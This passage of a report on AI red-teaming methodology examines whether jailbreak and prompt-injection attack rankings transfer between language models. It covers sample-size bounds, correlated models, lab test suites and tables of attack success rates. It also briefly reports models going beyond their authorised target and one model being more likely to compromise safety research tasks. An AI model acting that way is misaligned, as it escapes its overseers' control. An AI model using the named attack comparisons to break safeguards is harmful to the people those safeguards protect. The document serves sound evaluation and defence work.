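Suppose half of all systems rank the methods like system 1 and half like system 3. If two studies both cover two systems, one of each kind, the MMD between the studies is 0. If one study happens to include two systems like system 1 and the other two like system 3, MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.51 = 0.98, so the MMD is about 0.99. Larger studies are more likely to contain similar mixtures of the two kinds.

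A study can therefore have high external validity even if the ranking varies a lot between systems, because repeating the study would produce the same variation. In this example, a very large study would reliably show that A is best on half the systems and worst on the other half. That is useful to know, but a tester couldn't tell from it whether to use A on the next model.

Ties can also make validity look better than it is. When Matteucci and Neumann applied their measure to a large benchmark of language models, some tasks had a validity close to 1 at every sample size. This can happen when most of the models fail most parts of a task, because those models then tie whichever part the researchers draw. A comparison of attacks would have the same problem if every attack scored zero on most of the models.

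### 107 systems or 13

Let k̄ be the average similarity between the rankings on two randomly drawn systems. Over all possible pairs of studies, the average of MMD² is 2(1 − k̄)/n. Markov's inequality, a general rule about quantities that can't be negative, limits how often MMD² can exceed ε² to that average divided by ε². The tester wants this to happen with a probability of at most 1 − α, which gives a bound on n*, the smallest number of systems that is enough:

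n* ≤ 2(1 − k̄) / ((1 − α)ε²)

A k̄ of 0.74 corresponds to rankings that disagree on about 30% of pairs. With α = 0.95 and ε = 0.312, the tolerance that Matteucci and Neumann derive from an average disagreement of 5% of pairs, the bound for this k̄ is 2 × 0.26 / (0.05 × 0.312²), or about 107 systems.

Real attack rankings can be less alike than that. Nguyen and colleagues published success rates for eight attacks on three models. The average Mallows similarity between the models, calculated from those rates, is 0.66, which raises the bound to 141 systems. This figure is very rough because three models are too few to estimate k̄ well.

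Matteucci and Neumann call the bound "rather loose". With k̄ = 0.74, six systems are enough to bring the average of MMD² below ε². Markov's inequality then multiplies the requirement by 20, because it holds for every possible distribution. In large samples the distribution of MMD² has a known form, for which a factor of about four is enough. That would reduce the requirement from 107 systems to about 21.

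For a tighter estimate, Matteucci and Neumann use a power law. Let q(n) be the distance that a share α of pairs of studies stay within, when each study has n systems. For large n:

log q(n) + ½ log n ≈ β

The constant β depends on α, the kernel and how much the rankings vary. The distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many systems. A tester can estimate q(n) by running a small preliminary study and repeatedly drawing pairs of smaller studies from its results, then extrapolate to the size at which q(n) equals ε. For example, if 95% of pairs of five-system studies were within 0.5 of each other, a tolerance of 0.312 would need 5 × (0.5/0.312)² systems, which rounds up to 13.

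Matteucci and Neumann tried this on an existing comparison of 32 encoders, which turn categories such as colours into numbers that a learning program can use. They treated the datasets as the random factor and added ten at a time. After 20 datasets, they estimated that 13 would be enough, so the procedure stopped. The estimates from 30 and 40 datasets were both 12. They used the same α and ε as in the calculation that gave 107, but that calculation's k̄ of 0.74 doesn't come from the encoder data. The difference between 107 and 13 is therefore due both to the looseness of the bound and to a difference in how much the rankings vary.

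Neither number necessarily applies to jailbreak attacks. The encoder estimate applies to the pool of datasets in that comparison, and Matteucci and Neumann note that it extends to new datasets only if the pool is representative. They also checked the procedure's accuracy on only one artificial distribution of rankings.

### Are AI models independent draws?

All these calculations assume that the systems are independent, but language models often share training data, some are modified versions of others, and their mistakes are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026),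 the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

Correlated models provide less information than their number suggests. If every pair of n models has a correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to five models that classified software packages. Their correlation was about 0.52, so the five were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones.

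However, that estimate counts some ordinary agreement as dependence. Its baseline gives every package the same chance of a "yes", so models that correctly agree about an obvious package look dependent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that how alike models appear depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are studied.

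Similar errors on questions also don't prove that attacks rank the same way on two models. Chang and colleagues found that models trained on the same text with different random seeds broke on different prompts. The counting bound depends on whether A's win on one model makes a win on another more likely than it would be for two models drawn at random from the population.

In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, seeded random search beat tree search on all eight models, which gives a bound of 69% if the models are independent. But four of the eight belong to the Llama family (including Vicuna, a modified Llama model), and two are GPT models. Counting each family once leaves four systems and a bound of 47%. The right bound may lie between these figures, since the attack rankings were nearly the same on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 but almost unrelated on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

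### Does the sample represent the next model?

Independently drawn systems are useful only if they come from the right population. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, reviewed how models are chosen for jailbreak benchmarks and found that most benchmarks use models picked for convenience, by precedent or to suit a particular experiment. For their own benchmark, they ranked openly available chat models by downloads over the previous month and took at most one per company in each of two size classes. This gave ten models, but two dropped out when the hosting service changed its offerings.

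Their procedure is easy to repeat, and the limit per company reduces the number of closely related models, but it doesn't produce a random sample of the models a lab might care about. They excluded closed models, and popular models may differ from others in their safety training. The mix of sizes seems to matter too. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by about 21 percentage points on average across the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues suggest that some attacks may work differently on smaller and larger models because a model has to be capable enough to follow a disguised request.

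New models are even harder to cover, because nobody can sample next year's models at random today. Seeded random search did well on all eight models in the study by Chu and colleagues but almost never worked on some newer ones. A bound calculated from older models can't account for such a change. Testers can get some idea of the risk by ranking methods on models released before a certain date and checking whether the order holds on later ones.

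### What a mixed model adds

Counting wins ignores how large they are. A mixed model, a statistical model that treats some effects as fixed and others as random draws, uses the scores themselves. To compare testing methods, it can split each score into method, system and interaction effects, as described earlier, with a separate term for noise.

If the model treats the systems as random, it estimates how much the interaction varies across the population, which can be used to predict how often one method will beat another on new systems. Suppose A leads B by ten points on average, and each method's interaction has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the interactions are independent and normally distributed, A will beat B on about 68% of new systems. With a standard deviation of five points, A would beat B on about 92%.

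The estimates also show whether to spend a budget on more systems or more requests. The reliability of the methods' average scores is:

V(method) / (V(method) + V(interaction)/s + V(noise)/(s × n))

V is a variance, s is the number of systems and n is the number of requests per system. A reliability of 1 means that the measured averages are in exactly the same order as the true averages over the population. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for the methods' true averages, 15 for the interaction and 50 for the result of a single request.

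| Design | Requests per method | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 systems, 50 requests each | 150 | 0.52 |
| 3 systems, unlimited requests | Unlimited | 0.57 |
| 15 systems, 10 requests each | 150 | 0.76 |

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same pattern in real data on AI agents. They ranked language models that ran inside different scaffolds, which are the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. The models correspond to the testing methods in this report, and the scaffolds to the systems under test. Most of the nine benchmarks in their main dataset covered only two scaffolds, and the rest covered three. With so few scaffolds, adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. Their formula also has a term for tasks that favour particular models, which the simpler version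 above leaves out.

A mixed model still needs repeated measurements to separate the interaction from noise. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models in many languages, leaves out its most detailed interaction because it had only one result for each combination of model, test and language. A published table with one success rate per attack and model has the same limitation unless the researchers also release results for individual requests or repeat the runs.

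A statistical model can't make up for having too few systems. In a simulated example from Kishore's *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), three language models grade pieces of writing. The estimated variance in how generously they grade is 0.077, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with fewer than five independent models to treat their results as descriptive and not to generalise beyond the models they tested.

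Researchers can avoid estimating that variance by treating the models as fixed. In Kishore's example, this raises the reliability of the grades from 0.93 to 0.98, because disagreements between the three models no longer count as error. However, the higher figure applies only to grades from those three models. Similarly, an attack ranking that treats the tested models as fixed applies only to those models.

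### Why average ranks depend on the competitors

Researchers often compare methods by ranking them on each system and averaging the ranks. Adding a third method can then change the apparent gap between the first two, even if their scores stay the same. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example with 20 datasets. Algorithm A scores 50 and B scores 80 on ten of them, and the scores are reversed on the other ten. The two algorithms have the same average score, and each wins on half the datasets.

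Benavoli and colleagues then add algorithms C, D and E. The table gives the highest number to the best algorithm.

| Algorithm | Rank on datasets 1–10 | Rank on datasets 11–20 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

B now appears clearly better than A, and the difference is significant under a common test based on average ranks. All three new entries score between A and B on the datasets where B wins, which widens the gap in ranks there, but none does so where A wins.

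Average ranks could easily mislead in a paper that introduces a new attack along with several weaker versions of it. Suppose the new attack and an older one each win on half the systems, and four weaker versions always rank just behind the new attack. The new attack comes second where the older one wins, but the older one comes sixth where the new one wins, because the four weaker versions also beat it there. The new attack therefore has an average rank of 1.5 and the older one 3.5, even though each beats the other on half the systems.

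Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing two methods with a test that uses only those two methods' results. The sign test counts how many systems each method wins, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also considers the size of the differences. In their comparison of real classifiers on 54 datasets, the difference between the same two classifiers was significant under the test based on average ranks in seven of ten cases, depending on which two other classifiers were included. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time.

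## Choosing testing methods for a lab's evaluation suite

An AI lab usually has results from only a few earlier models to guide its choice of testing methods for a new one. The choice also depends on what the lab wants to know. It needs the methods that work best on the new model if it wants to find that model's worst failures, but it needs to test the new model and the previous one under the same conditions if it wants to know whether the new one is safer.

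### What labs and government testers run

Labs use a mixture of fixed and adaptive tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that the company published with the model in September, includes these:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Same inputs for every model? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | Prewritten prompts | Yes |
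| Prompt injection benchmark | 1,804 attacks from public competitions | Yes |
| Prompt injection against browser agents | Attacks developed on the older Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes |
| Prompt injection against coding agents | An automated attacker trained on earlier Claude models | No |
| Cyberattack tasks | A language model that plays a human attacker | No |
| Outside red teaming | Contracted testers | No |

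Anthropic says it uses adaptive tests because fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", since a model may resist them and still fail against new ones. The adaptive tests still keep many things constant. In the cyberattack test, every model faces the same attacker, which may call the model up to 400 times, and an automated check determines whether the attack achieved its goal. The inputs vary depending on how the model responds.

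Anthropic also changes its tests between releases. For Fable 5.1 it removed two cyberattack tasks, added seven and upgraded one grader, then reran the whole test on three earlier models. The main topics it tests change more slowly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for the November release, which again covers influence campaigns, prompt injection and an automated audit of the model's behaviour.

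OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% in the same set. According to its safety overview, the company also has internal and external testers try to jailbreak its models, and it fixes the weaknesses they find. It also adds tests after incidents. One of these, prompted by an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, measures whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

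*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against successive versions of Gemini, so each version faces the same methods.

Government testers contribute attacks and results. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped the security company Gray Swan create the prompt injection benchmark that Anthropic uses. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took its 28 attacks from government red-teamers, Anthropic's bug bounty programme and published research. The UK institute also found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

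### When a fixed test favours one model

A fixed set of attacks compares models fairly only if no developer has specially prepared a model for those attacks. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. A suite containing only that technique would show an enormous improvement, even if the model were just as vulnerable as before to every other attack. Developers can also prepare a model more broadly. SC Media reports that Anthropic trained Fable's classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers. If a lab then tests the model with the same red-teamers, the result may not show how the model would do against a different attacker.

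The opposite bias occurs when attackers built the inputs against one of the models being compared. That model tends to do worse because the attacks fit its particular weaknesses, so Anthropic no longer reports benchmark results for models that were targets in the competitions. The remaining bias, which is harder to remove, arises because Gray Swan selected attacks that had transferred well between target models. The benchmark therefore mostly measures weaknesses that models share and may miss one that only a new model has.

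Changing a benchmark's scenarios and attacks makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on this benchmark had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts when the model was released. The September card lists 4.8% for the same model. By then, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the test included cases in which a safety classifier passes a request to an older model. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the new version, which is half of Opus 5's old figure but about a fifth of its new one.

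A stronger attacker can change how models rank. Gray Swan built two versions of Shade, its automated attacker for coding agents, and trained the newer one for longer on more varied attacks. Each version had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on each model with extended thinking. The last column shows results with added probes, which look for hidden instructions in what an agent reads.

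| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

The stronger attacker won on all four models, so the two attackers ranked the same on each. But Opus 5 went from second most robust against the earlier attacker to least robust against the stronger one. A lab that kept using the earlier attacker on Opus 5 would have had a regret of 88 points. With probes, Fable 5.1 moved from third to first. The attack success rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve, because Gray Swan trained both attackers on the scenarios used in the test.

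The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly measure Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5.1's cyber classifier blocks a request. Of the requests that received a valid response, Opus 4.8 answered 95% with the earlier attacker and about 64% with the stronger one. Neither attacker succeeded on any request that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Sonnet 5 had no fallback in the first test. Comparing the two is still useful to customers, who get Fable 5.1 and its fallback together, but it is weak evidence of how robust Fable 5.1 would be alone.

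### One method, a portfolio or a fresh choice

A lab looking for the worst failures can run the method that did best on earlier models, run several different methods, or compare many methods on each new model and spend most of its budget on the best one. The first option is the cheapest, and the last loses most of the savings from reusing an old ranking.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models, and their results show how much a small portfolio can gain. Persuasion had the highest average success rate across the models, as scored by their rubric judge. The table adds layered fiction as a second method.

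| Choice | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 22% | 100% | 36% |
| Layered fiction | 30% | 32% | 50% |
| Better of the two | 30% | 100% | 50% |
| Best of all eight | 30% | 100% | 50% |

Using persuasion alone leaves a regret of 8 points on Llama 2 and 14 on Qwen3. Adding fiction reduces both to zero. The pair may do even better if a request counts as broken when either attack succeeds. On Qwen3, between 50% and 86% of requests would then count as broken, depending on how much the two attacks' successes overlap. Fiction adds only one response per request to the five that persuasion used.

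However, this is the only one of the 28 possible pairs that matches the best score on every model, and such a pair is easy to find after seeing the results. A fairer check is to choose the pair on two models and test it on the third. Choosing on Vicuna and Qwen3, or on Llama 2 and Vicuna, again gives persuasion and fiction, with no regret on the remaining model.

Results on Llama 2 and Qwen3 can't determine which pair of methods to choose, because fiction has the best score on both models and every pair that contains it looks equally good. On Vicuna, the regret is zero if fiction's partner is persuasion, 36 points if it is genetic search or rewriting, and 68 if it is translation. Picking the partner with the next-best average would lead to persuasion, but this one success is the only evidence for that rule. Before relying on the pair, a lab should test it on models that played no part in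 the choice. As with a single method, matching the best score on ten out of ten independent models would show only that the pair does so on at least 74% of the population.

A portfolio needs methods that fail on different models, so combining the methods with the most first places can also be a poor choice. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of 13 attacks, either seeded random search or nested tasks had the best score on at least eight of the ten models, but both failed completely on Qwen2.5-Max. Pairing seeded random search with guided conversation instead limits regret to 44 points on those models, compared with 73 for the first pair.

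Zhu and colleagues used a portfolio at another stage of testing. To measure how well a jailbroken model could still answer difficult science questions, they tried ten ways of prompting it for an answer. No single way was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks, so they ran all ten and kept the best score. This avoids underestimating the model, but the highest of ten noisy scores tends to be somewhat too high.

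Choosing attacks afresh for each model protects a lab from relying on an old ranking that no longer holds. The work involved depends on how many attacks the lab compares and how many requests it tries them on. Testing eight attacks on 50 requests each takes 400 attempts, compared with 100 for two attacks. Using fewer requests reduces the work but makes the lab less likely to pick the better attack. If two attacks have true success rates of 50% and 36%, the better one has about a 92% chance of coming out ahead with 50 requests each, counting a tie as half a win. With ten requests each, the chance is about 74%.

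The lab should then measure the chosen attack on new requests, since the attack that wins a small trial often scores well partly by luck. In an extreme example, Shukla and colleagues' encoding attack won on a small sample but then succeeded on only 5.1% of new requests.

Human testers can choose each step as they go. Anthropic reports that the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found 11 candidate breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those ten led to a working exploit, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. This weakness appeared only when the testers combined answers from two models, so a fixed list of single prompts could not have exposed it. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent a similar number of requests and got nothing that could help an attacker.

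Choosing testing methods afresh for each model makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a lab uses persuasion on its old model and fiction on its new one because those methods work best on each. The two scores may be fair estimates of each model's worst case, but only if the lab searched equally thoroughly for a good method both times. The lab can make the comparison safer by also running every newly chosen method on the older model, as Gray Swan did when it ran the stronger coding attacker on all four Claude models.

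### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers attack image classifiers by making small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. They have long had to deal with the fact that some attacks fail against particular defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that use the same settings for every model. An image counts as broken if any of them succeeds.

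Three of the attacks use gradients, which show how the classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel. Some defences make gradients useless without making the classifier much safer. Gradient attacks then miss errors and make the classifier look more robust than it is. The fourth attack tries random changes instead of using gradients, so it can still find those errors.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a standard portfolio of attacks, on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robustness was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. This is strong evidence that a standard portfolio can be better than the attacks developers choose for their own defences. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety, because Croce and Hein had also improved the individual gradient attacks.

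Developers can design defences around a standard portfolio of tests. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test in 2020, but its organisers worried about this and also invited attacks adapted to individual models.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks under a common limit on calls to the model. It scores an attack on each classifier by how close it comes to the best result that any of the attacks achieved there, then averages over classifiers, which is close to measuring average regret. Only a few attacks consistently outperformed the others. This supports using a short list of strong attacks but gives little evidence about the order of the rest, and an attack with a good average can still fall far short of the best result on one classifier. *AttackBench* also found faults in several implementations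 that kept attacks from working properly, so the same attack could rank differently depending on whose code a tester used.

### The case for a fixed suite

Fixed suites have several advantages over adaptive attacks. Every model gets the same inputs, so a difference in scores can't come from a search that happened to find stronger attacks against one model. Other testers can rerun the suite and should get similar results. Fixed suites also take less computation, since each attack needs only a response and a verdict, whereas an adaptive attacker may need hundreds of calls and a second model. Adaptive results also vary more between runs. Anthropic now runs its cyberattack test eight times per model to narrow the error bars.

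These advantages depend on the suite still being able to tell models apart. The earlier coding attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Sonnet 5, but the stronger one succeeded in 19.5%. A score near zero on an old suite may therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attacks are out of date. Tests that send only one message have a similar weakness. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo evaluated OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2, jailbreak success rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in conversations with several turns.

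Updating the attacker solves this but breaks the comparison with older models. This happened in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, where Franco used a newer attacking model on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 on even a few hundred of the old requests would have helped separate the attacker's effect from the difference between the two targets.

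A lab can therefore keep a small fixed suite for comparisons and add an adaptive portfolio to look for the worst failures. Whenever it changes either, it should run the old and new versions side by side on at least one earlier model. Timm and colleagues, who left adaptive methods out of the first version of their leaderboard, plan to revise its methods periodically and will need a similar comparison. Keeping some attacks out of training also helps. Anthropic does this with the 110 environments in its browser test.

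### Records that would let others check a ranking

Outsiders can check whether a ranking transfers only if testers publish every method's score on every model, including the methods that failed. A single score for a model's resistance to jailbreaks mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the attacks chosen. Publishing results for each request would be even better, because they show how often two attacks succeed on the same requests and how much of the gap between their scores could be chance.

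The records also need to state each method's budget, including calls to the target, calls to other models and the rule for stopping early. They should give the exact configuration. Anthropic discloses that Gray Swan's earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed some models to think, because a default setting had changed. This mislabelling matters because the stronger coding attacker succeeded on 19.5% of attempts against Sonnet 5 with thinking and 40.3% without. The records should also show how often a fallback model answered, or a reader could mistake the weaknesses of Opus 4.8 for those of Fable 5.1.

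Judge errors need a separate figure for each method. Franco used a quick automated scorer during the attacks, and then had a panel of five models check every apparent success. On Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 54.4% of the apparent successes from tree search but only 15.5% of those from refinement. Dividing the confirmed successes by these shares gives the success rates that the quick scorer alone would have reported:

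| Attack on Opus 4.8 | Quick scorer | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 49% | 7.7% |
| Tree search | 16% | 8.5% |
| Persuasion | 5% | 3.0% |

Refinement would have appeared three times as successful as tree search, instead of slightly less successful. The two attacks did not cover exactly the same requests, but that can't explain the change, because the panel checked the same responses as the quick scorer. The panel's figures for refinement may be too low, because that attack stopped as soon as the quick scorer reported a success, so a false positive could end a search that would have succeeded later. The panel also never saw the responses that the quick scorer rejected, so the number of real successes the quick scorer missed is unknown.

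A lab may not want to tell attackers which methods work best on its newest model. It could still publish the table with code names for the methods, as long as each method keeps the same name across releases. Readers could then calculate tau and regret between releases without learning what the attacks are.
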